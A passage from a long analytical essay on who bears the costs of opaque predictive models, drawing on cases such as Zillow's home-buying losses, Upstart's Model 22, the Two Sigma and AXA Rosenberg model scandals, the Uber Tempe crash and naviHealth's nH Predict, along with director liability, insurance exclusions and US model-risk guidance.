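The investors' allegations, as the trial judge summarised them in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), point even more clearly to strategy. Zillow had told investors that it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month, but it was falling behind its rivals, so it started "Project Ketchup" to buy faster. Until then it had based its offers on the algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts. Under the new programme, purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7 percent. The case settled before a trial tested these allegations.

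A rough calculation shows how much of Zillow's $304 million write-down such increases could explain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. A 7 percent increase on a home at that price is $28,000, and the write-down comes to about $31,000 for every home Zillow bought that quarter. If managers had added the full 7 percent to every offer, the increases could explain nearly all of the write-down. If they had added 2 percent on average, the increases could explain about a quarter of it. The managers knew they were raising the price, so the increases themselves were not opaque.

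A company can lose money in this business even if its algorithm is right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the company follows its algorithm and offers $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other. The first owner declines and the second accepts, so the company overpays by $20,000 on the only home it buys. Economists call this the winner's curse. A manager can understand it and lower the company's offers to allow for it without knowing how the algorithm reached either number.

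Opacity may still have delayed Zillow's diagnosis of its losses. When a home sells at a loss, the price paid for it combines the algorithm's error with the manager's increase, and only someone with records of both can separate them. KSL notes that Zillow said in October it was pausing purchases because of shortages of labour and supplies, and announced only in November that it had overpaid. But homes resell within months, so the overpayment would soon have shown up in the accounts whatever kind of model Zillow used. Based on the public evidence, most of the loss came from forecasting and strategy.

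### Upstart's cautious model

Opacity played a larger part in what happened to Upstart in 2025. Upstart develops credit models and arranges loans, most of which banks and other investors fund. In May 2025 it launched Model 22, which uses neural networks at every level, whereas earlier versions used them only in the bottom layer. An investor's complaint, *Anthony Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc* (2026), quotes a call that August in which an analyst asked what kinds of people the new model approved that the old one would have rejected. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said there was "not really one simple answer", because the model's power came from many small relationships in the data. Upstart raised its forecast of fee revenue for the year from $920 million to $990 million.

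In the next quarter, applications rose by more than 30 percent, but the share that turned into loans fell from 23.9 to 20.6 percent. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company's index of economic risk had risen slightly over the summer, and the model responded by approving fewer people, charging higher rates and offering smaller loans. Fee revenue was about 6 percent below the company's expectations. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, said the model was "maybe overreacting", but he also said the system was behaving exactly as designed and "we don't overrule the model".

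Gu explained more specifically that Upstart estimates changes in the economy from a sample of borrowers, and that the model had reacted partly to random variation in that sample. His team had found a way to cut this measurement error by about half. So Upstart's staff could find a cause and partly fix it, even though nobody could describe in a sentence whom the model approved. They could not tell how much business they had wrongly turned away through caution, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

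Investors were less reassured. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the shares opened 14.8 percent lower the next morning, although profit had been three times what analysts expected. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies called the company's explanation "confusing", and one at Citizens Bank wrote that such misreadings added to the uncertainty about Upstart's models. The fall had narrowed to 9.7 percent, or $4.49 a share, by the close, according to Dunn's complaint. With about 98 million shares, Upstart lost roughly $440 million in market value.

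Upstart had also cut its forecast of the year's fee revenue by $44 million and missed expectations for new loans, which would have hurt any lender's share price. Nobody can say how much of the $440 million came from doubts about a model that outsiders can't examine. The analysts' comments suggest that some of it did, even though an unusual number of loans hadn't gone bad.

Dunn sued in April 2026. *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes his case as at least the second securities suit over Upstart's risk algorithms. He alleges that executives overstated Model 22's accuracy while it was already overreacting, and he will have to show that they knew their statements were misleading or were reckless about it. Such suits give executives a reason to make modest claims about a model they don't understand but, like customers' lawsuits, they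 also make it riskier to study the model.

### Limited liability and diversification

Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but no more. This *limited liability* hardly matters at a company with Zillow's reserves, but at a small lender it can remove the financial reason to understand a model.

In the earlier example, the opaque model earns the lender an extra $4 million a year, with a 4 percent yearly chance of failure that a $500,000 study would halve. Now suppose a court would make the lender compensate its customers in full, so that a failure costs it $150 million instead of $50 million. The table shows what shareholders can expect each year from the opaque model, depending on the value of their stake.

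| Value of shareholders' stake | Their loss after a failure | Expected yearly result without the study | Expected yearly result with the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $150 million | −$2 million | +$0.5 million |
| $30 million | $30 million | +$2.8 million | +$2.9 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | +$3.2 million | +$3.1 million |

Shareholders of the largest lender want either the study or an interpretable model. But if their stake is worth less than $25 million, they do better with the opaque model and no study, even though the law makes the lender liable for everything. The rest of the $150 million falls on the bankrupt lender's creditors, including the customers it harmed. Minimum capital requirements for banks reduce this problem because they give shareholders more to lose.

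Diversification weakens shareholders' interest in a different way. An investor whose savings were split equally among 500 companies, including Upstart, lost about 0.02 percent of those savings when Upstart's shares fell. Such an investor has little reason to find out how one lender's model works, and wants each company to take any gamble that pays off on average. They still benefit from a study that raises expected profit, for instance by finding a pricing mistake in two months instead of eight, but they won't give up expected profit just to reduce the risk at one company.

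Diversification protects shareholders only against failures that happen separately. If hundreds of lenders buy the same vendor's model, one flaw can hurt them all in the same year. An investor who owns shares in all of them has more reason than any single lender to want someone to understand that model.

### What executives lose

A chief executive, unlike a diversified shareholder, often has a job, a reputation and much of their wealth tied to one company. That should make executives more careful than shareholders about a rare disaster. But executives can sell their shares while the news about a model is good.

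According to Dunn's complaint, Girouard sold 208,335 Upstart shares for more than $13.5 million between May and November 2025, or about $65 each. At the closing price on the day after the November call, the same shares would have sold for $8.7 million. Executives commonly schedule sales months ahead, so these sales do not show that he expected the price to fall. But they illustrate how someone paid in shares can keep gains made while investors thought better of the model than they later did.

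A board can cut an executive's pay after a failure, as JPMorgan's did when it halved its chief executive's pay following the bank's 2012 trading loss. Rules that the US stock exchanges adopted in 2023 require listed companies to take back executives' bonuses, but only if the companies have to correct errors in past accounts. Writing down homes because the company now expects to sell them for less does not normally count as correcting an error, so executives could keep past bonuses after a loss like Zillow's.

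These episodes also did not end the careers of the people closest to them. Jeremy Wacksman, one of the three executives whom Zillow's investors sued, became the company's chief executive in 2024. According to Dunn's complaint, Gu was due to take over as chief executive of Upstart in May 2026.

### When directors answer personally

Shareholders elect directors to supervise the executives. The directors' duties depend on where the company is incorporated, which for many large US companies is Delaware. Upstart is a Delaware corporation, while Zillow is a Washington corporation, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Real Estate Exchange, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025).

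Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but they can't excuse bad faith. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge accepted that directors could be liable for failing to supervise a company, though he called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's supreme court held that directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they had one and consciously ignored problems reported through it. In either case, the shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

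Procedure also makes these claims hard to bring. Because the claim belongs to the company, any money recovered goes to the company, and a shareholder must usually first show that the board could not be trusted to decide whether to sue its own members. The shareholder needs specific facts to show this and has to find them before the court will order anyone to testify. Shareholders can ask to inspect company records, but Delaware narrowed that right in 2025.

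Courts do let some claims against directors proceed. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a case against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because its board had no process for hearing about food safety. A similar claim against Boeing's directors, filed after two crashes of its 737 Max, survived a motion to dismiss in 2021. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

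Both cases involved deaths and products subject to strict safety rules. By contrast, in 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, reasoning that misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring illegal conduct. Under that reasoning, directors would be unlikely to be held liable for losses from a bad price forecast, but they would be more at risk if they ignored repeated complaints that a lending model broke discrimination law. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, executives can also face such claims over problems in the areas they manage.

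This duty encourages boards to set up committees and receive regular reports on their models, but it does much less to ensure that committee members understand the models. Directors are liable for consciously ignoring warnings, and an opaque model may produce few warnings that a director would recognise.

### Recovering the loss from a vendor

A company that bought its model can try to make the vendor pay, and two contract terms largely determine how much it recovers. A *liability cap* limits the total the vendor owes, often to one year's fees. An *indemnity* is the vendor's promise to cover particular claims by outsiders, such as a claim that its product infringes a copyright.

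The lender in the example can recover at most 1 percent of a $50 million loss if it pays its vendor $500,000 a year and the contract caps liability at that amount. It may recover less, because software vendors often promise only that a product will work as documented, and a credit model can do so while setting the wrong prices. The lender may also have to prove that the fault lay in the model and not in the lender's own data, using evidence that the vendor keeps as a trade secret.

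Vendors have a reasonable case for the cap. A vendor that sells to 100 such lenders collects $50 million a year, but a flaw that hit all the lenders at once would cost them $5 billion, which the vendor could not pay. The vendor also does not control what data each lender feeds into the model or which borrowers the lender applies it to.

The cap still discourages research by the vendor, which could do it most cheaply. A single $500,000 study could halve the chance of failure for every lender and save each one an average of $1 million a year. But the vendor would save only $10,000 a year per lender in capped damages, so unless it fears losing business, the study pays for itself only if the vendor has more than 50 lenders. Smaller vendors would need lenders to share the cost or pay a higher price in exchange for a higher cap. A cap also binds only the companies that signed the contract, so it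 does not by itself stop a lender's injured customer from suing the vendor.

How a vendor earns its money can matter as much as the cap. Fees made up $259 million of Upstart's $277 million in revenue in the quarter when its model became more conservative, so Upstart lost fees when the model refused good borrowers. If the model had instead approved too many bad ones, the banks and investors funding the loans would have taken most of the initial losses. Upstart would have taken losses on the $1.2 billion of loans it held itself, and would have lost fees later if the banks and investors stopped funding new loans.

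### Insurers are writing AI out of their policies

Insurance is the other way to pass on a loss, and many older policies cover AI without mentioning it. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, says that if a hiring tool discriminates, the company's employment or directors' insurance may cover the loss. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025.

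Three of the new exclusions come from Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for US insurers. The insurer Berkley wrote a much broader one for its own policies. The National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces Berkley's wording in full.

| Exclusion | Insurance it applies to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
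| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Claims arising from any use or development of AI, or from statements about it |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. Directors and officers insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, and many policies also cover investors' suits against the company.

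Verisk's forms are optional. In July 2026, Insurance Journal reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected most kinds of business insurance to get some AI exclusion soon, but thought some insurers would hold back for fear of losing customers, or would cover the risk for a higher premium. There was no leading court case on how to interpret the exclusions.

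### Do the exclusions reward legibility?

Verisk's forms exclude cover for generative AI, whether or not anyone understands the model. A company that has studied its chatbot for a year loses the same cover as one that installed it yesterday. The forms don't apply to most of the opaque models that lenders use, since boosted trees that predict defaults are not generative AI. Refusing someone a loan also seldom causes the kinds of injury listed.

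Berkley's exclusion applies to predictive models, and it may apply to interpretable ones too. It defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions". A logistic regression fitted to past loans arguably meets that definition, so a lender that switched from boosted trees to such a model might still have no cover. The exclusion makes no exception for companies that can explain their models, though Jones Day notes that courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, which could help the lender. The exclusion also applies to claims that a company's AI policies were inadequate and to demands that the company investigate the risks of its AI.

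Losing insurance can still give a company a reason to study its model. Suppose an insurer covers the lender's own $50 million loss for a premium equal to its average loss, $2 million a year. If the premium doesn't depend on what the lender knows about its model, the $500,000 study saves the lender nothing. Without insurance, the study saves it an average of $1 million a year, so the lender has reason to pay for it. But a $50 million loss could then bankrupt the lender. If it has little capital, its shareholders may prefer to skip the study and leave its creditors to bear any loss beyond that capital.

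An insurer could provide the same incentive without that danger by halving the premium for a lender that did the study, but it would need a way to check that the study had made the model safer. Policies written specifically for AI could include such a discount. Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's of London, are among those already selling these policies, according to the National Law Review. Whether companies are rewarded for understanding their models will depend on what evidence the insurers ask for and how much it changes the premium.

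## What falls on the engineers who build the model and the staff who use it?

A company usually insures its directors against blame for its mistakes, but the people who build a model or work with it every day seldom have this protection. Engineers can gain as well as lose when nobody understands the model. They take longer to find faults, but their own mistakes and choices are also harder for others to see. Front-line staff mostly lose, because they are closest to the customer when something goes wrong.

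### Engineers looking for faults

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations and found that most explanation methods in use served engineers debugging their own models, while few served the people the models affected. Suppose an engineer at a lender computes attributions for a new model and sees that the customer's account number contributes heavily to the score. Older accounts have lower numbers and seldom default, so the model has been using the number as a rough measure of the account's age. The engineer can remove it before launch without anyone outside the team needing to know.

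Later work suggests that these methods help less with faults an engineer doesn't already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a misleading signal in the training data of image models. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the signal to someone who hadn't been told what it was. The explanations did badly, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a misleading signal that the model wasn't using, which would lead an engineer to try to fix a fault that didn't exist.

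If the launch date doesn't move, the time an engineer loses on such searches comes out of evenings or out of other checks.

But an engineer may also prefer that nobody else understands the model. Colleagues can't question a threshold they don't know about, and a company can't easily dismiss the only person who knows why the model works. Cases at two investment firms show how much damage this can do, although a specialist could have read the parameters and code that caused the faults.

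### Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York hedge fund that uses many models to predict securities prices and trades on the predictions. In January 2025 it settled a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms. The SEC found that many employees had unrestricted access to a database holding the parameters of some trading models, the numbers that control how a model behaves (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). Staff had pointed out the weakness, and the firm took four years to deal with it.

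Jian Wu, a researcher at the firm, allegedly took advantage of this. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), he secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they largely copied the forecasts of the firm's existing models.

Copying matters because a firm combines its models' forecasts. If two models make errors of the same size and the errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has half the error variance of either one, so the firm can reasonably place a larger bet. If the second model only repeats the first, the average is no more accurate than the first model alone, but a firm that thinks the two are independent will still place the larger bet. Two Sigma therefore required each new model to add something to the existing predictions. Stempel (2025), in *US charges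 Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud*, reports that, according to the authorities, the firm used Wu's models more and more because it believed they met this requirement.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu got past the firm's checks by testing his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and by changing their parameters after the firm had approved them. He said he earned $2.8 million in 2021. The firm paid him about $23.5 million for 2022.

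The altered models made money overall, so the firm's total returns alone would not have shown the harm to some clients. According to the West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025), Two Sigma said the models had produced $450 million in unintended gains, some of it in funds in which its own employees invest, and $170 million in losses for other clients. Those clients lost money on trades the firm had not meant to make for them.

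By comparing outputs, employees eventually noticed that those of Wu's models were more similar to other models' than they should have been. They did not need to understand how any of the models worked. Prosecutors allege that after the firm began to investigate, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

Two Sigma paid $165 million to the clients who had lost money and $90 million in penalties. It cancelled $8 million of grants it had awarded Wu for 2021 and 2022, but Stempel reports that it had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for those years. Cancelling an award was much easier for the firm than getting cash back. The firm paid about fourteen times the amount of those bonuses, so this is the invented lender's bonus problem on a larger scale.

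Wu denies responsibility for the losses. ThinkAdvisor reports that in a December 2023 court petition he blamed "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions" and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. The regulator's finding about the database makes it believable that they could, but it does not show that the firm allowed changes like the ones he is accused of making. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the criminal charges in September 2025, and those charges remain allegations. The SEC is separately asking a court to make him give up his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business.

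### AXA Rosenberg

Too many people could change the models at Two Sigma, whereas AXA Rosenberg, a Californian money manager controlled by the French insurer AXA, let too few people read its model. Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder and chairman, had written the original version, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) found that only he and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code. The SEC listed his mastery of the model among the reasons he had so much authority in the firm.

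Others would have struggled to check the code even with permission. Rosenberg was moving it to Eiffel, a programming language so obscure that new researchers had to learn it on the job and AXA's auditors could not audit the work effectively (Larcker and Tayan, 2013, *Risk Management Breakdown at AXA Rosenberg*).

One part of the model measured risk, and another, the optimizer, weighed that risk against expected returns to choose a portfolio. In April 2007 two programmers connected a new version of the risk part to the optimizer. Some of the risk figures were decimals and others were percentages, and the programmers' code failed to convert them. The optimizer then gave far too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as a fall in oil prices that hurts a whole industry.

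Larcker and Tayan put the error at a factor of ten thousand for some risks, which is what one would expect if the optimizer worked with variances, the squares of volatilities. A volatility of 20 percent gives a variance of 400 if it is written as 20, and 0.04 if it is written as 0.20.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and simulations didn't reveal the mistake. The board had asked for a model that took more market risk, so everyone expected the simulated portfolios to look riskier, and the error made them look that way.

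In June 2009 an employee comparing the next version with the current one found the missing conversion and urged his superiors to fix it at once. Rosenberg told everyone who knew to keep quiet and wait for the next release. The employee asked whether to tell the chief investment officer, and Rosenberg said no.

Clients were already complaining that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries. The error partly explained this, but the firm blamed volatile markets. In September its investment committee approved a change that fixed the error for American portfolios, though some members did not know the error existed. In October a director asked about the model's poor results, and Rosenberg answered that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive about the error in late November, and clients learned of it in April 2010.

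The error cost 608 of 1,421 portfolios a total of $217 million. The rest were unaffected or gained from the extra risk. The firm repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty, while Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The firm and Rosenberg also agreed to pay $65 million to settle a lawsuit by investors, Insurance Journal (2011) reports. Many clients left, and the firm's assets under management fell from $135 billion in 2007 to $20 billion by the end of the investigations, though falling markets and weak returns must explain part of that drop.

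The SEC took action against the firms and Rosenberg, but not against the two programmers. It also declined to charge a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive. SEC (2012) explains that he had played a limited role in the concealment and was the first to offer to cooperate. He had resigned by then and retired from the industry.

The original mistake was a common programming error that anyone who read the relevant code could have understood. Because it was concealed, portfolios ran for another three to four months on a model that the people in charge knew was wrong. Rosenberg owned or controlled 21 percent of the group and received a share of its fees, so he had a lot to lose if clients found out. The employee who wanted the error fixed had no such stake and no authority to order the fix.

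### Moral crumple zones

The consequences can also fall on people who had no part in building the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. This moral crumple zone instead "protects the integrity of the technological system", and also shields the people who designed it and set the conditions for its use.

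One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open after an automatic shutdown, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

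Early headlines blamed human error, and even the president's commission, which found systemic faults at the plant, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that the operators made wrong decisions because they had wrong information. Managers had also left a recurring problem with clogged filters unfixed and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

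She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. Judging whether someone has become a moral crumple zone therefore requires asking what that person could have done differently, and what happened to the others who could have prevented the harm.

### The test-car operator in Tempe

Elish's paper opens with a crash whose legal outcome was still unknown when she wrote. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who sat at the wheel, to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

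The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

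Vasquez could not have changed any of this, but the board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to supervise its operators or guard against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

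In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the next year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within weeks of the crash. It said it regretted the death and made changes, including putting a second operator back in the car.

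Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she needed no instrument to see that someone was in the road. But Uber designed a system that relied on one person paying constant attention through hours when almost nothing happened, and only that person was convicted. A fairer result would have put more blame on the company while still holding her responsible.

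The crash also shows that a moral crumple zone can form even when the company that built the system can interpret it. Investigators could reconstruct the software's behaviour to a fraction of a second, and Uber's engineers had chosen the rules that mattered most. But the person in the driving seat got no warning until a fifth of a second before the impact, which was too late to act on.

### naviHealth and the predicted length of stay

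Vasquez had to overrule a machine and failed to, whereas staff at naviHealth reportedly risked their jobs if they overruled the company's software too often. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages the care of older Americans who leave hospital for a period in a nursing home. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay.

In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, using internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set a target for that year of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, down from 3 percent. Employees who missed the target could be disciplined or fired. For a patient predicted to stay 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If a case manager's results were averaged over many patients, they would have had a little more freedom, but would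 have needed shorter stays to offset a long one.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month. They allege that the company used nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that when patients and doctors asked to see the predictions, staff refused, saying the predictions were proprietary. If so, the case managers had to defend the date a patient's care would end without being able to show anyone where it came from.

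UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit and that nH Predict is a guide for planning patients' care, which does not decide what the insurance covers. It says coverage decisions follow Medicare criteria and the terms of each patient's plan, and that physicians make any decision to refuse cover. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. He did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

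This reply puts the responsibility on people, and it may correctly describe who signs the decision. But if the reported target existed and managers enforced it, the employees had much less discretion than the reply implies, and a patient sent home too early would be told that a human had made the choice. That would fit Elish's idea better than the Tempe crash does, except that no court or regulator has so far punished a case manager. According to the families, most of the harm fell on patients.

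### When is it safe to overrule the model?

A simple calculation shows how blame affects what staff do with a prediction. Let p be the chance, in the employee's own judgement, that the prediction is wrong. Suppose the employer blames the employee with probability a for overruling a prediction that was right, and with probability b for following one that was wrong. The employee's chance of blame is then

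(1 − p) × a for overruling, and p × b for following.

An employee who wants to avoid blame is safer overruling the model only when p, the probability that its prediction is wrong, is greater than a / (a + b). Here a is the chance of being blamed for overruling a correct prediction, and b is the chance of being blamed for following a wrong one. If a and b are equal, the employee should overrule whenever the prediction is more likely wrong than right. But an employee who followed the model can point to it as an excuse, so b may be lower than a. If a is 60 percent and b is 20 percent, the employee needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the prediction is wrong before overruling is safer.

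Staff can challenge a model's prediction more easily when they can see the reasons for it. A case manager who sees that nH Predict has no record of a patient's second fracture may become 90 percent sure that the predicted stay is too short, and can defend a longer one to a supervisor. Without those reasons, the same case manager might stay only 60 percent sure and send the patient home.

Giving staff a target for agreeing with the model removes this benefit. An employee who overrules the model then has a 60 percent chance of being blamed, whether the prediction was right or wrong, while one who follows it has at most a 20 percent chance. Even an employee who is certain that the model has made a mistake is safer going along with it. A company that spends money on explanations for its front-line staff but grades them on agreement with the model therefore wastes most of that money. Some employees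 will still overrule the model for the patient's sake and take on the higher risk of blame themselves.

The calculation leaves out the effort of noticing that something is wrong. Vasquez had strong reason to overrule the car, since following it led to her criminal conviction, but the threat of blame did not make her watch the road.

### The career risk of speaking up

Employees who see a problem and ask the company to change the model can take a greater risk than those who overrule a single output. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people whose job was to make technology companies' AI more responsible. Most had little formal authority, so they had to persuade product teams one at a time. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs".

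They described three obstacles. Their companies prioritised launching products, and a concern raised late could delay a launch. Managers rewarded progress on measurable goals, and the harm a team avoids is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships their influence depended on. Because the company had made no one responsible for acting on such concerns, the person who raised one risked being seen as an obstruction. This risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

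Engineers outside these specialist roles report something similar. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), based on a survey of 115 people who work on software and 21 interviews, found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their ethical concerns resolved. Insecure personal circumstances held some of them back. An engineer whose visa depends on the job has more to lose from arguing with a manager than a colleague who can easily find other work or, like some researchers at AI laboratories, resign in protest.

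Both studies rely on what people chose to tell interviewers, and people with bad experiences may have been more eager to talk. The interviews explain why speaking up feels dangerous, but don't show how often it ends a career. There is firmer evidence that some companies make speaking up harder. In its 2025 settlement with Two Sigma, the SEC also found that the firm had made departing employees sign agreements stating they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings.

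Opacity adds to the risk because a concern about an opaque model is harder to prove. An engineer who thinks a scorecard takes off too many points for a missed payment can point to the number, and a colleague can check it in an afternoon. With boosted trees, the engineer may have only an odd pattern and two conflicting attributions, which are weak grounds for delaying a launch. Even proof isn't always enough. The employee at AXA Rosenberg could point to the exact fault in the code, but the news still took five months to reach the chief executive.

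## What falls on the staff who validate and approve models?

An engineer who doubts a model usually can't stop the company from using it. In a bank, validators and compliance officers have more say in that decision. They can catch a fault before it costs anyone money, but they seldom get credit, because nobody can show that a model they turned down would have failed.

### Blame for a failure, pressure over a delay

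The invented lender's opaque model earns an extra $4 million a year and has a 4 percent yearly chance of a failure that costs the lender $50 million. Suppose a validator wants three more months of testing, which would reveal a fault, and repairing it would halve the chance of failure. The delay costs the lender $1 million in extra profit but avoids $500,000 in expected losses. After launch, the repair reduces expected losses by $1 million a year, so the lender recovers the net cost of the delay within six months.

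The team lead who proposed the model loses $50,000 in bonus during those three months and avoids only $5,000 in expected blame. The repair then saves the lead $10,000 a year, so it would take four and a half years to recover the remaining $45,000. The lead therefore has good reason to tell the validator to hurry.

What the validator does may depend on how much a refusal hurts. Suppose the validator, like the compliance officer in the earlier example, has a 50 percent chance of taking the blame for a failure and would then lose $1 million. Let p be the model's yearly chance of failure, and let D be what refusing the model costs the validator each year in smaller raises and missed promotions. A validator who thinks only of money approves the model when

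p × $500,000 < D

If D, the validator's penalty for blocking a model, is zero, the validator blocks every model that could fail. At $5,000, the validator approves models with a chance of failure below 1 percent. At $50,000, that limit rises to 10 percent, above the 8 percent at which the firm itself starts losing money. The right limit for the firm and its customers together is 2.7 percent, which would take a penalty of about $13,000. But the pressure comes from colleagues who want to launch, and they aren't trying to set the penalty at that level.

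The firm could reward validators for rightly refusing to approve a model, but it can't tell which refusals were right, just as a lender can't tell which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the firm pays validators for every fault they report, they will probably report a lot of trivial ones.

### When compliance officers pay personally

US regulators occasionally fine compliance officers personally. Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, which transfers money through shops and other outlets. In 2014, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sought $1 million from him, accusing him of failing to cut off outlets despite strong signs that they were helping fraudsters. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and agreed to stay out of compliance work at money transmitters for three years.

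In a later case, U.S. Bank used software to flag transactions that might be money laundering, but capped the number of alerts based on how many staff it had to review them. When the bank's own tests found suspicious transactions below the cutoff, it stopped the tests. In 2018 the bank agreed to pay about $613 million. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000, and said his subordinates had warned him about the caps. Hiring more reviewers would have raised the bank's costs years before the penalties came.

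Such cases are rare. SEC officials have said they mainly charge compliance officers who join in misconduct, mislead regulators or wholly fail to do their job, so the agency is unlikely to charge an honest officer who misjudges an opaque model. A manager who has received a warning, as LaFontaine had, is at greater risk, because a memo about a fault can protect its writer while exposing the superior who read it to liability. British law goes further than American law by requiring banks to name the senior managers responsible for each area.

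### The 2011 guidance

For fifteen years, the standard account of a validator's job in US banking was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. The regulators argued that a model's developers and users should not have the final say on it, because "model risk is ultimately borne by the bank as a whole".

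They defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers scorecards, boosted trees, and even methods that start from expert opinion, as long as they produce a number. A model can be risky because it contains errors or because people misuse it, for example by applying a scorecard built for car loans to mortgages.

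Suppose a bank wants to replace its scorecard with boosted trees. Under the 2011 guidance it would go through roughly these steps:

1. The bank enters the new model in an inventory, which records the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use and the people responsible for it.
2. The developers test the model, including under unusual conditions, and document it well enough for a stranger to understand how it operates.
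3. Validators examine its *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the design, data and choice of variables make sense.
4. They compare its predictions with what actually happened, including in a period the developers did not use to build it.
5. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank rejects the model or keeps it under tight limits until someone fixes them.
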